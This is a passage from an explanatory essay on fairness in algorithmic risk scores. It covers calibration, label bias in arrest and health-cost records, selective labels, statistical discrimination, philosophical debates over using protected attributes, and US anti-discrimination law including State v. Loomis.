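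Even a score that uses race can be miscalibrated for ethnic groups that its categories don't distinguish. Kerlikowske and colleagues couldn't separate Pacific Islander women, who have an increased risk of advanced breast cancer, from several other groups. Khor and colleagues combined Pacific Islanders with Asian patients. Finer categories would reveal any errors for these patients, but each category would contain fewer people from whom to estimate risk.

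## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

The proof of group calibration applies to whatever outcome the data record. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its data show only whom the police arrest. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the data have label bias, which means that the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest varies by group. A score can then be perfectly calibrated for arrests but badly miscalibrated for crimes, even if nobody designed it to discriminate.

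### Calibrated for arrests but not for crimes

Let Y be the outcome of interest, Y′ the recorded outcome, and S = E[Y′ | X, A] the optimal aware score for the record. The proof guarantees that E[Y′ | S, A] = S. Therefore

E[Y | S, A] = E[Y′ | S, A] + E[Y − Y′ | S, A]
= S + E[Y − Y′ | S, A].

The last term is the average recording error among members of one group with the same score. The score is calibrated for Y only if this error is zero in every group at every score. For a yes-or-no outcome, sufficiency requires only that the error at each score be the same in every group. For example, if the police miss half of all offenders in both groups, the score understates everyone's risk but remains sufficient.

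In a hypothetical example, a court has released 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, 20 percent of the people over 25 commit a crime, as do 40 percent of the younger people. The police arrest a quarter of the offenders in group A and half of those in group B, and they arrest no one who hasn't committed a crime.

| Group | Age | People | Offenders | Arrests | Aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
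| a | Over 25 | 500 | 100 | 25 | 0.05 |
| a | Younger | 500 | 200 | 50 | 0.10 |
| b | Over 25 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 0.10 |
| b | Younger | 500 | 200 | 100 | 0.20 |

The score is calibrated for arrests in both groups, so an auditor who has only arrest records will find nothing wrong. But among people with a score of 0.10, 40 percent of those in group a commit a crime, compared with 20 percent of those in group b. If the court detains everyone with a score above 0.15, it will jail the younger members of group b and release equally dangerous members of group a.

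The blind score is 0.075 for people over 25 and 0.15 for younger people, whatever their group. It fails the calibration test for arrests, but it is sufficient for crimes. An auditor in this court who relies on arrests will therefore reject the blind score, which gives equally dangerous people the same score, and approve the score that uses group membership, even though it gives them different scores.

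### Health costs as a measure of illness

Researchers can measure label bias directly only if they have data on both the recorded outcome and the outcome it stands in for. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had both for a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems apply scores of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

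The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

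The score was close to calibrated for costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements are a useful check because diagnoses can have label bias too, as people who see doctors less have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

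The two results are compatible because black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes other than lack of insurance, including transport, competing demands from work, black patients' lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of them.

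Adding race to the algorithm would not have solved this. At the score levels reported, black patients' costs were only 3 to 4 percent higher than those of white patients with the same score, so using race to predict costs would have changed the scores very little.

To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This probably overstates what a better score could achieve, because the simulation used people's actual illnesses, and a real score has to be computed before those are known.

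The researchers then trained three models on the same data, again without race, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They compared the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients under each model.

| Predicted outcome | Black share of top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
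| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of black patients, while the models differed much less in how well they found expensive or ill patients. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have thought that the choice of outcome didn't matter.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

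The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions, without adding race or any formal fairness constraint.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

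Nobody has an equally good second measure of crime. There is evidence that arrests overstate the differences between groups in drug offending. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites research in which minority drug offenders were more likely to be arrested than white people who committed the same crimes. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes a study of Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas raised the arrest rate for black people who delivered drugs.

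A common reply is that developers should predict arrests for violent crimes instead. Police have less discretion over whether to make these arrests, and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the racial mix of offenders that victims report. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this reply on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white.

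| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

These records are biased in the opposite direction from drug arrests. Police arrested white offenders at a higher rate than black offenders for every offence, by a wide margin for robbery and assault. A score trained on such arrests could therefore understate the risk of violence from black defendants relative to white ones.

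Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were black. In Nashville and its surroundings, police made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were black. Arrest rates were similar for both races within each area, but half of Tennessee's incidents with black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5 percent of those with white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

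Geography explains the gap, but arrests still aren't a fair measure for a statewide score that leaves out location, because the score would be trained on records that miss more of the assaults by black offenders. When the researchers adjusted for location and other circumstances, the racial difference almost disappeared for assault but remained clearer for robbery. They warn that even the direction of these estimates changed depending on which sample of crimes they used.

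These data also have large gaps, because they cover only crimes known to the police and some agencies may not report incidents that end without an arrest. Florida was not among the 16 states, so the results may not apply to COMPAS in Broward County. An arrest rate per crime also exaggerates the effect on a person who offends repeatedly. At the robbery rates above, someone who committed five robberies would have an 89 percent chance of at least one arrest if white and 65 percent if black, assuming each arrest is independent.

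The reply is therefore only partly right. Arrests for violent crimes don't show the bias that critics of drug arrests expect, but they still depend heavily on the location and type of crime. For instance, a score that predicts arrest will badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because about three in four reported rapes in these data led to no arrest.

One way to estimate a group's missing crimes is to divide its arrests by the share of its crimes that lead to arrest, then subtract the arrests. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys on drug use and on crime victims to make such estimates for groups defined by age, gender and race. But surveys can't show which missing crimes a particular defendant committed.

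Another approach is to calculate how much label bias would overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) develops a method for this and applies it to COMPAS. The results can be sensitive to how often reoffenders are caught. In a simplified, hypothetical version, if police had caught 80 percent of the black reoffenders with a COMPAS score of 7 and 72 percent of the white ones, the rearrest rates of 61 percent for black defendants and 60 percent for white defendants would correspond to true reoffending rates of 76 and 83 percent. Swapping the two detection rates would reverse the gap.

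### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Even an accurate record can be incomplete. A court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lending data may have little label bias, because a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict, but the labels are still selective.

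A score trained on released defendants estimates E[Y | X, A, released]. This equals E[Y | X, A] only if, among people with the same recorded information, those released are as risky on average as those detained. Judges often see things that aren't in the record, so this condition can easily fail.

Suppose all defendants in two groups have the same record, but half of each group has a relative in court who offers to help. A defendant's risk of reoffending is 10 percent with that help and 50 percent without it. The judge releases everyone in group a, but only people with a relative present in group b. Among those released, 30 percent of group a and 10 percent of group b reoffend. A score of 0.3 for group a and 0.1 for group b is calibrated for everyone whose outcome the court can observe, although the true average risk is 30 percent in both groups.

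The judge's harsher treatment of group b makes its members look safer. If the court trusted the score and released all of them, they would reoffend at three times the predicted rate. The same problem limits the lending audit by Coots and colleagues.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes partial solutions. ProPublica measured reoffending over the first two years in which a defendant was not in jail, which provides outcomes for many detained people. But time in jail might make someone more likely to offend. Researchers can also use the inconsistency of human decisions. If a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would detain, their later behaviour is evidence about similar people the strict judge detained. This doesn't help with defendants whom every judge detains.

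### Training a score on biased records

*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) studies whether a developer can achieve sufficiency for the true outcome using only biased records. The paper assumes that recording errors depend on a person's true outcome and group, but not on their other features.

For a yes-or-no outcome, let d be the share of true cases in a group that the record shows as cases, and f the share of other people whom it wrongly shows as cases. If q is the group's true outcome rate at some score, the recorded rate is

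q′ = f + (d − f)q, and therefore q = (q′ − f) / (d − f).

If a score is sufficient for the record, q′ is the same in both groups at each score. When d or f differs between the groups, q must differ too, except possibly at one score where the two groups' formulas agree. In the invented court, f is zero, so a recorded rate of 0.1 corresponds to a true rate of 0.4 in the group where d is 0.25 and 0.2 in the group where d is 0.5.

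Zhang and colleagues state a version of this for outcomes with any number of categories. They also prove that if errors occur at the same rates in every group, a score that is sufficient for the record is sufficient for the truth. (Their exact formula for the size of the gap treats the average error rates as the same at every score. This fails when the mix of groups changes with the score. In the invented court, it implies an overall crime rate of 27 percent at a score of 0.10, when the actual rate is 30 percent. Comparing the groups directly avoids the problem.)

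Their method adds a penalty during training. The penalty corrects for errors in the record and estimates how much a person's group helps to predict the true outcome once the score is known. Calculating it requires the rate of recording errors in each group. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can estimate these rates from biased records without further information or assumptions. The method also assumes that errors don't depend on other features, which is false for arrest records because the chance of arrest in Tennessee varies so much by city.

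Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, four of which they biased themselves. In one test on the Adult census data, they relabelled three quarters of the high-earning women as low earners. Ordinary training on these labels produced a sufficiency gap of 0.029 for the true outcome. The penalty reduced the gap to 0.016, close to the 0.013 from training on correct labels, and did not reduce accuracy.

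A score trained with this penalty had the smallest gap in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and artificial bias. But two of those seven scores had AUCs of 0.26 and 0.23, so they ranked people worse than guessing would. The main tests also used the true error rates, and used correct labels to choose among models. A real developer would rarely have either. With estimated error rates, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but it improved accuracy less.

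The other four datasets contained real labelling errors. In three of them, ordinary training gave a gap below 0.01, so there was almost nothing to correct. Two of those three were also poor tests of discrimination between people, because they compared images with and without a face, or in colour and greyscale. In the fourth, which contained 856 students' exam results, the penalty reduced the gap by 0.001 to 0.027, depending on the training method. But training on correct labels also left a gap of 0.05, so label bias may have caused little of the gap.

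### When the protected attribute corrects a biased record

Whether a score should use the protected attribute depends partly on where the bias lies. If the outcome is accurate but a feature is biased, using the attribute can correct the score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of past drug arrests. If police catch black sellers more often, two arrests indicate fewer sales for a black defendant than for a white one. A model that uses race can give the black defendant's arrests less weight. Race may play a similar role in the cancer model of Zink and colleagues, where family histories were less informative for black patients.

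If the recorded outcome is biased, a model that uses the protected attribute learns to reproduce the bias. If police catch one group more often both before and after scoring, the two biases can cancel, so that the score predicts arrests accurately but is still wrong about crime.

Suppose that each crime a person has committed adds 10 percentage points to their risk of committing another. A biased record includes a quarter of the crimes committed by group a and half of those committed by group b. The table compares equal numbers of people from each group who have two recorded past crimes.

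| Biased record | Aware score, a / b | Blind score | True risk, a / b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past crimes only | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% / 40% |
| Outcome only | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.075 | 20% / 20% |
| Both | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% / 40% |

When both records are biased, two recorded crimes mean eight actual crimes in group a and four in group b. Members of group a with that record are therefore twice as likely to offend again, but half as likely to be arrested if they do. These differences cancel out, so knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction of arrests, and the score is calibrated for arrests with or without it. The similar rearrest rates of black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score could result from this kind of cancellation, but they don't show that it happened.

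Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a rule for when to leave a feature out of a score that predicts the recorded outcome. Leaving it out reduces the score's squared error for the true outcome if, among people who are alike in every other feature, its correlations with the recorded and true outcomes have opposite signs. The rule requires the score to depend linearly on the feature, which is always the case when the feature has only two values.

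Their main example is whether a defendant lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Compared with someone who has the same number of past arrests but lives elsewhere, this defendant has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, a model that uses it will raise the score of the less dangerous person.

The researchers illustrated the rule with the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. No record of the true offences exists, so they had to simulate them. Leaving out location improved predictions only when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Because the offences were simulated, this result is not evidence that the assumption is true of the county.

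Health data allow a better test. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features, including race, sex, age and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. For every programme size they tried, the model with fewer features selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more black patients. That model left out both past costs and demographics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race.

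A developer can apply the rule only with some evidence about the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting that outcome for a small sample when collecting it for everyone would be too expensive. A few hundred careful medical examinations, for example, might be too few to train a new model but enough to check whether adding race to an existing model improves or worsens its predictions of illness.

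## Whether accurate use of a protected attribute is wrongful or unlawful

Suppose a developer has accurate records of the right outcome, and race or sex still improves the prediction. A score that uses that attribute can be more accurate and also calibrated in every group. Philosophers disagree about whether using such a score is wrong, and the law often forbids using it even though the score is accurate.

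### Statistical discrimination

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone treats people differently by group because group membership predicts something the decision maker cares about. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how employers who feel no hostility towards a group might still pay its members less.

In Phelps's model, an employer gives applicants a test that measures their ability with some random error. If ability and error both have normal distributions, the formula that turned noisy risk estimates into scores also gives the best estimate of the ability of someone who scores T:

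m + k(T − m),

where m is the average ability in the applicant's group, and k is the share of the variation in the group's test scores that reflects real differences in ability. Suppose that k is 0.5, and that average ability is 50 in group a and 40 in group b. If an applicant scores 60, the employer's best estimate is 55 for a member of group a and 50 for a member of group b. With a perfect test, k would be 1, both estimates would be 60, and the employer would have no use for the group.

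The estimates can differ even if the groups have the same average ability. Suppose the average is 50 in both, but k is 0.8 in group a and 0.4 in group b because the test is less reliable for group b. A score of 70 then gives an estimate of 66 in group a and 58 in group b, while a score of 30 gives 34 and 42. The less reliable test hurts strong applicants from group b and helps weak ones.

Each of these estimates is the optimal aware score for ability, E[ability | T, A]. A decision maker who acts on an optimal aware score therefore practices statistical discrimination whenever the protected attribute changes someone's score, even if the score is calibrated. A lender with a calibrated score has no reason to consider an applicant's group again, but only because the developer has already considered it.

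Arrow showed that predictions based on group membership can cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose training costs a worker $5,000 and pays $8,000, but only in a skilled job, and an employer can't tell who has trained until after assigning the jobs. If the employer offers skilled jobs only to group a, members of group a will train and members of group b won't. The employer's prediction about each group is then right. The opposite predictions would have been equally right if the employer had offered skilled jobs only to group b. An audit would find the predictions calibrated, even though the groups have the same ability and would behave the same way if the employer treated them alike.

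### Hedden's argument from coin flips

The best-known philosophical defence of calibration is Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria proposed as requirements of fairness and looks for an obviously fair algorithm that violates them.

In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Every coin has a label with its true probability of landing heads. The algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels indicate:

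| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could predict better. Nobody in room B seems to have grounds for complaint. Yet the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness, which leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement.

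Hedden also argues directly for calibration. If a score of 0.3 meant a 20 percent risk for women and a 40 percent risk for men, anyone who took the score at face value would in effect treat people differently because of their sex. He finds this argument compelling, but he thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. An algorithm might also have to be blind to protected attributes and their proxies.

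The coin example can't count against calibration because its algorithm reports the true probabilities. The optimal score is provably calibrated for any group whose membership adds no information to the inputs, and the rooms in the example are such groups. To show that calibration is unnecessary, a critic needs a score that is fair but less than optimal. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a chapter on correcting algorithms after the fact, considers possible examples from ordinary hiring, where people don't usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias. For instance, if 80 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women whom an interviewer rates as strong do well, few people would accuse her of unfairness on that basis alone. This intuition weakens if she has known about the gap for years and could easily correct it, which is closer to the position of a lender with thousands of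 repayment records.

In a footnote, Hedden considers the conflict between calibration and blindness. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 10 percent chance of heads and all those in room B have a 30 percent chance. No algorithm can be calibrated in both rooms without using the fact of which room a coin is in. Hedden says this might be a true dilemma, in which any choice is unfair in some way. But if he had to give up one of the two requirements, he would rather give up blindness.

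This is easier to accept for rooms than for race. Hedden acknowledges that nobody has oppressed people because of their room, and that a room doesn't influence how a coin lands. He replies that a single counterexample, however unrealistic, is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is a good defence of his case against the other ten criteria, but it doesn't support the claim that using race is fair. To support that claim, the rooms would have to resemble races in whatever way makes racial discrimination wrong.

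Hedden also suggests that unfair results may call for changing something other than the score. In his analogy, a city worried about how congestion charges affect poor drivers could cut income tax for low earners instead of complicating the charge. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate score and use a different cutoff for each group, though race-based cutoffs would probably be illegal in the United States.

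### Beliefs and decisions

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how the judge treats that defendant. Hellman would instead compare the ratio of false positive to false negative rates in each group, since an unequal ratio may indicate that a tool errs on the side of caution with one group but not with another.

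In Hedden's example, this ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm uses the same cutoff in both. The example doesn't refute Hellman's view, because she treats an unequal ratio only as a reason to suspect unfairness. The data might be biased, or the tool might be compounding an earlier injustice, but someone would still have to investigate whether either was true.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that calibration can matter for treatment as well as belief, depending on who uses the score. They adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. Roughly, discrimination requires treating someone worse because they belong to a socially important group, in a way that makes the group worse off or that stems from animosity or a belief that the group is inferior.

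In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob get film recommendations with a score for how likely they are to enjoy each film. Watching a good film is worth 1, watching a bad one is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. A film they have probability p of enjoying is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Ann's scores equal them, she gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Suppose Bob's scores are too high by 0.2, capped at 1. He then watches every film with a true probability above 0.3 and gains an average of 0.21. Loi and Heitz conclude that the system discriminates against men if it does this to men in general.

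Their calculation assumes that a calibrated score equals the true probability for each film, which is a much stronger condition than calibration. If Bob got a score of 0.5 for every film, his scores would be perfectly calibrated, because he would enjoy half of the films. But he would gain nothing from them, so he would be better off with the miscalibrated scores. The example shows that men can suffer from worse information than women get, and that calibration doesn't prevent this, as the example of the official who ignored one group's records also showed.

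In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge keeps prisoners in prison if a tool labels them high risk. The tool uses different cutoffs for men and women to make the false positive rates equal, so the label predicts reoffending better for one sex than for the other. Loi and Heitz count only the harm to people who would not have reoffended. On average this harm is the same for men and women, so they find no discrimination despite the lack of calibration.

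Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a footnote that their conclusion depends on whom they average over. Suppose 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women would reoffend, and the false positive rate is 20 percent for both. The judge then wrongly keeps 12 percent of all male prisoners and 16 percent of all female prisoners in prison. Loi and Heitz are still right that no single statistical criterion follows from their definition of discrimination. A patient who uses a risk score to choose a treatment is more like Ann and Bob than a defendant is, because somebody else makes the decision about the defendant.

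### What a score means for one person

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration is a fact about a group and not about each of its members. People confuse the two, on this account, when they defend calibration by saying that the same score then means the same thing for everyone, as they often do. A person belongs to many groups, and the outcome rate among people with their score may differ between them. Choosing which rate applies to the person is known as the reference class problem, which philosophers have argued about since the nineteenth century.

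Hu gives an example with eight groups of equal size, in which everyone has a score of 8 out of 10. The table shows how many people in each group have the outcome.

| Race and age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 20 | 90% | 70% |

The rate is 80 percent for each race, each age, and each combination of race and age, but it is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her risk is 80 percent if the judge considers only her race, 67.5 percent if he considers only her sex, and 70 percent if he considers all three facts. Calibration by race doesn't determine which number he should use.

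The example also shows that calibration doesn't always remove a judge's incentive to consider race. Race adds no information if he sees only the score, but it does if he also sees each defendant's age and sex. Among 20-year-old women with a score of 8, 60 percent of black defendants and 70 percent of white defendants have the outcome. Among 35-year-old women with that score, the rates are 80 and 60 percent.

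The optimal aware score avoids this problem. If it used race, age and sex, it would give Emily 0.7, and none of those facts, alone or combined, would improve the prediction further. Calibration by race requires less than this. A defender of the aware score can therefore answer part of Hu's objection by citing how the developer built the score, but not by citing a calibration test.

A score can be calibrated for groups defined by the facts it uses and still be miscalibrated for other groups. If a judge learns that a defendant has a disability that the score ignores, for example, the score may be wrong for people like her. Every imperfect score is also miscalibrated for the people it got wrong, but nobody can identify those people in advance, so the groups that matter are those that a judge could recognise but the score ignores.

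Hu concludes that calibration lacks the special connection to fair treatment of individuals that its defenders claim. This seems correct. Checking calibration is still useful because it can show that a score systematically misleads people about one group, but calibration only describes averages.

### Treating people as individuals

A common objection to using race or sex is that everyone has a right to be judged as an individual. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) use this idea against Hedden in *People are not coins*. The label on a coin in Hedden's example describes that coin alone, and one could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times, whereas a recidivism score is based on what other defendants did. They argue that judging someone this way is wrong unless something outweighs it, and that equal error rates might be part of what makes it acceptable. We could then draw no conclusions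 about most real scores from Hedden's example.

Two ways of pricing car insurance illustrate the difference between predicting from a person's own past and predicting from other people's behaviour. One model learns only from the customer's own driving, and the other learns from drivers who resemble the customer in age, sex and other ways. In interviews, some people accepted the first kind of prediction but objected to the second.

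The legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out that even individual evidence depends on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that one can generalise from a person's own history without using anyone else's, just as one can learn about a coin by tossing it repeatedly.

This is possible in principle, but it rarely produces a sensible estimate. Judged only by her own record, a driver who has had one accident in two years has a 50 percent risk of an accident each year, while a driver who has had none in two years has no risk. An insurer knows that both numbers are absurd because it has seen many other drivers. If the average risk is 5 percent and two years of driving get a weight of 0.1, better estimates are 9.5 and 4.5 percent. Phelps's employer uses the same formula. The driver's own record affects her premium, but the insurer needs other people's records to know by how much.

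The objection that it is wrong to judge people by what others have done applies to almost every risk score, including those that leave out race and sex. COMPAS, for example, predicts a defendant's behaviour from what happened to other defendants who gave similar answers to its questionnaire. The objection therefore doesn't explain why a lender may generalise about people who have missed a payment but not about women.

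More precise versions of the principle reach different conclusions. Viganò and colleagues summarise several:

- Lippert-Rasmussen takes treating people as individuals to mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. This favours the aware score, and condemns a score that gives everyone their group's average.
- Benjamin Eidelson thinks it requires giving weight to the choices through which people have shaped their lives. This favours a borrower's payment history over their race, but it also counts against age and parents' credit scores.
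- Sarah Moss asks people to keep in mind that any individual might be an exception to the statistics. A judge can do this while reading a score, but a developer can't build it into the number.

Nobody they discuss regards the principle as absolute. Moss gives the example of an emergency doctor who uses a patient's race because doing so makes the treatment more likely to save the patient's life. The patient whom the doctor judges by race is also the one who benefits. In lending, the benefit of accuracy goes first to the lender. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness treat bias as a departure from maximum profit, and so reflect the decision maker's interests. Kasy would rather measure how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups.

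If discrimination has made a group poorer and therefore more likely to default, charging its members more adds to the damage. This seems a better objection to an accurate score than the claim that it generalises. It applies to black borrowers, whose interest rates would rise if the lender in the audit used race, but not to the women whom the same lender overcharges because it leaves out sex. It also applies to a blind score that has the same effect through other features, so it isn't specifically an objection to using race as an input.

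### Accurate but illegal scores in the United States

American law gives special importance to a decision's inputs. It distinguishes disparate treatment, in which someone uses a protected attribute to make a decision or intends to discriminate, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unequal effects without adequate justification. A score that uses a protected attribute risks being disparate treatment however accurate it is.

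In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not charge women more than men for their pensions, even if the difference matched each sex's average pension costs. The department had required female employees to contribute about 15 percent more than men because women live longer on average, which makes their pensions cost more. The court accepted that this generalisation was true, but held that the policy violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, because the law protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man.

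The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) recounts that Congress passed the act in 1974 to ban lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. The act makes no exception for a lender who can prove that race or sex predicts default. But it does let lenders use age in a statistically sound credit scoring system if they don't count an older applicant's age against them.

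This ban on disparate treatment can forbid a score that would remove a disparity. For example, the platform in the lending audit overcharged women, but it isn't allowed to add sex to its model to correct this. It can look for other information that explains why women default less often, but if it finds none, the law requires it to keep a score it knows is wrong on average for women.

The law can also treat two scores differently even if they give everyone the same number. In the example of the lender with 400 borrowers, browsing histories that revealed each borrower's group produced the same scores as using the group itself. Using the group as an input is disparate treatment. Using browsing histories is much harder to challenge on that ground, unless someone can show that the lender deliberately chose them as a substitute for the group.

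The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The US Employment Service had been reporting scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, so that employers would choose similar shares of applicants from each group.

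Percentiles within groups are used to achieve independence rather than calibration, but the ban also covers adjustments meant to improve calibration. Suppose a test predicts that women will perform worse than they do. An employer who adds points to women's scores to correct the error violates the act, as does one who subtracts points from a group whose performance the test overstates. The employer can still replace the test with a better one or give it less weight for everyone.

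### Constitutional limits and State v. Loomis

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds courts and other public bodies. Judges apply "strict scrutiny" to government decisions that classify people by race, and allow such a classification only if it is necessary for a compelling purpose. A classification by sex faces a somewhat easier test, under which it must serve important aims and be substantially related to them.

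A real statistical difference may not justify treating people differently, even by sex. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state showed that police had arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women. The men's rate was eleven times as high, but the Supreme Court thought a 2 percent rate was far too weak a reason to restrict all young men. The problem was how Oklahoma used the difference, since a score of 0.02 for men and 0.0018 for women would have been calibrated.

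The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more receptive to the argument from accuracy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged the use of his COMPAS scores at sentencing, partly because the tool took account of sex. Both sides accepted that men reoffend more often than women on average, but disagreed about how COMPAS used this fact. Loomis thought it raised men's scores directly, while the state argued that the tool only compared each offender with others of the same sex.

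The court ruled against Loomis. In a passage that Hellman quotes, it reasoned that including gender "serves the interests of institutions and defendants, rather than a discriminatory purpose" if it makes the tool more accurate. This argument is most convincing for women, because a tool that ignores sex overstates their risk. It is less convincing for men whose scores rise when the tool includes gender, although the rise should be small where most defendants are men.

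The ruling is narrow. Loomis relied on his right to due process, which includes a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and did not bring an equal protection claim. He also failed to show that the sentencing judge had relied on his sex. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to let it determine a sentence. It also required warnings to accompany the scores, including one about studies in which researchers had questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts, and its reasoning about sex doesn't extend to race.

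Hellman nevertheless thinks some algorithms could lawfully use race. She agrees that a court couldn't label white defendants high risk at a score of 6 and black defendants at 8. But an algorithm might use race only to decide how much weight to give other facts. For instance, if unstable housing predicts reoffending for white people but not for black people, the algorithm could count it only for white defendants.

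Hellman bases this on two kinds of racial classification that courts have allowed. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court accepted questions about race in the census because collecting information is different from acting on it. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), an appeals court allowed police to look for a black suspect because they were relying on a victim's description rather than on a general belief about black people and crime. Hellman infers that a use of race counts as disparate treatment only if its effect is direct and it relies on a generalisation about a racial group. She argues that changing the weight given to housing meets neither condition.

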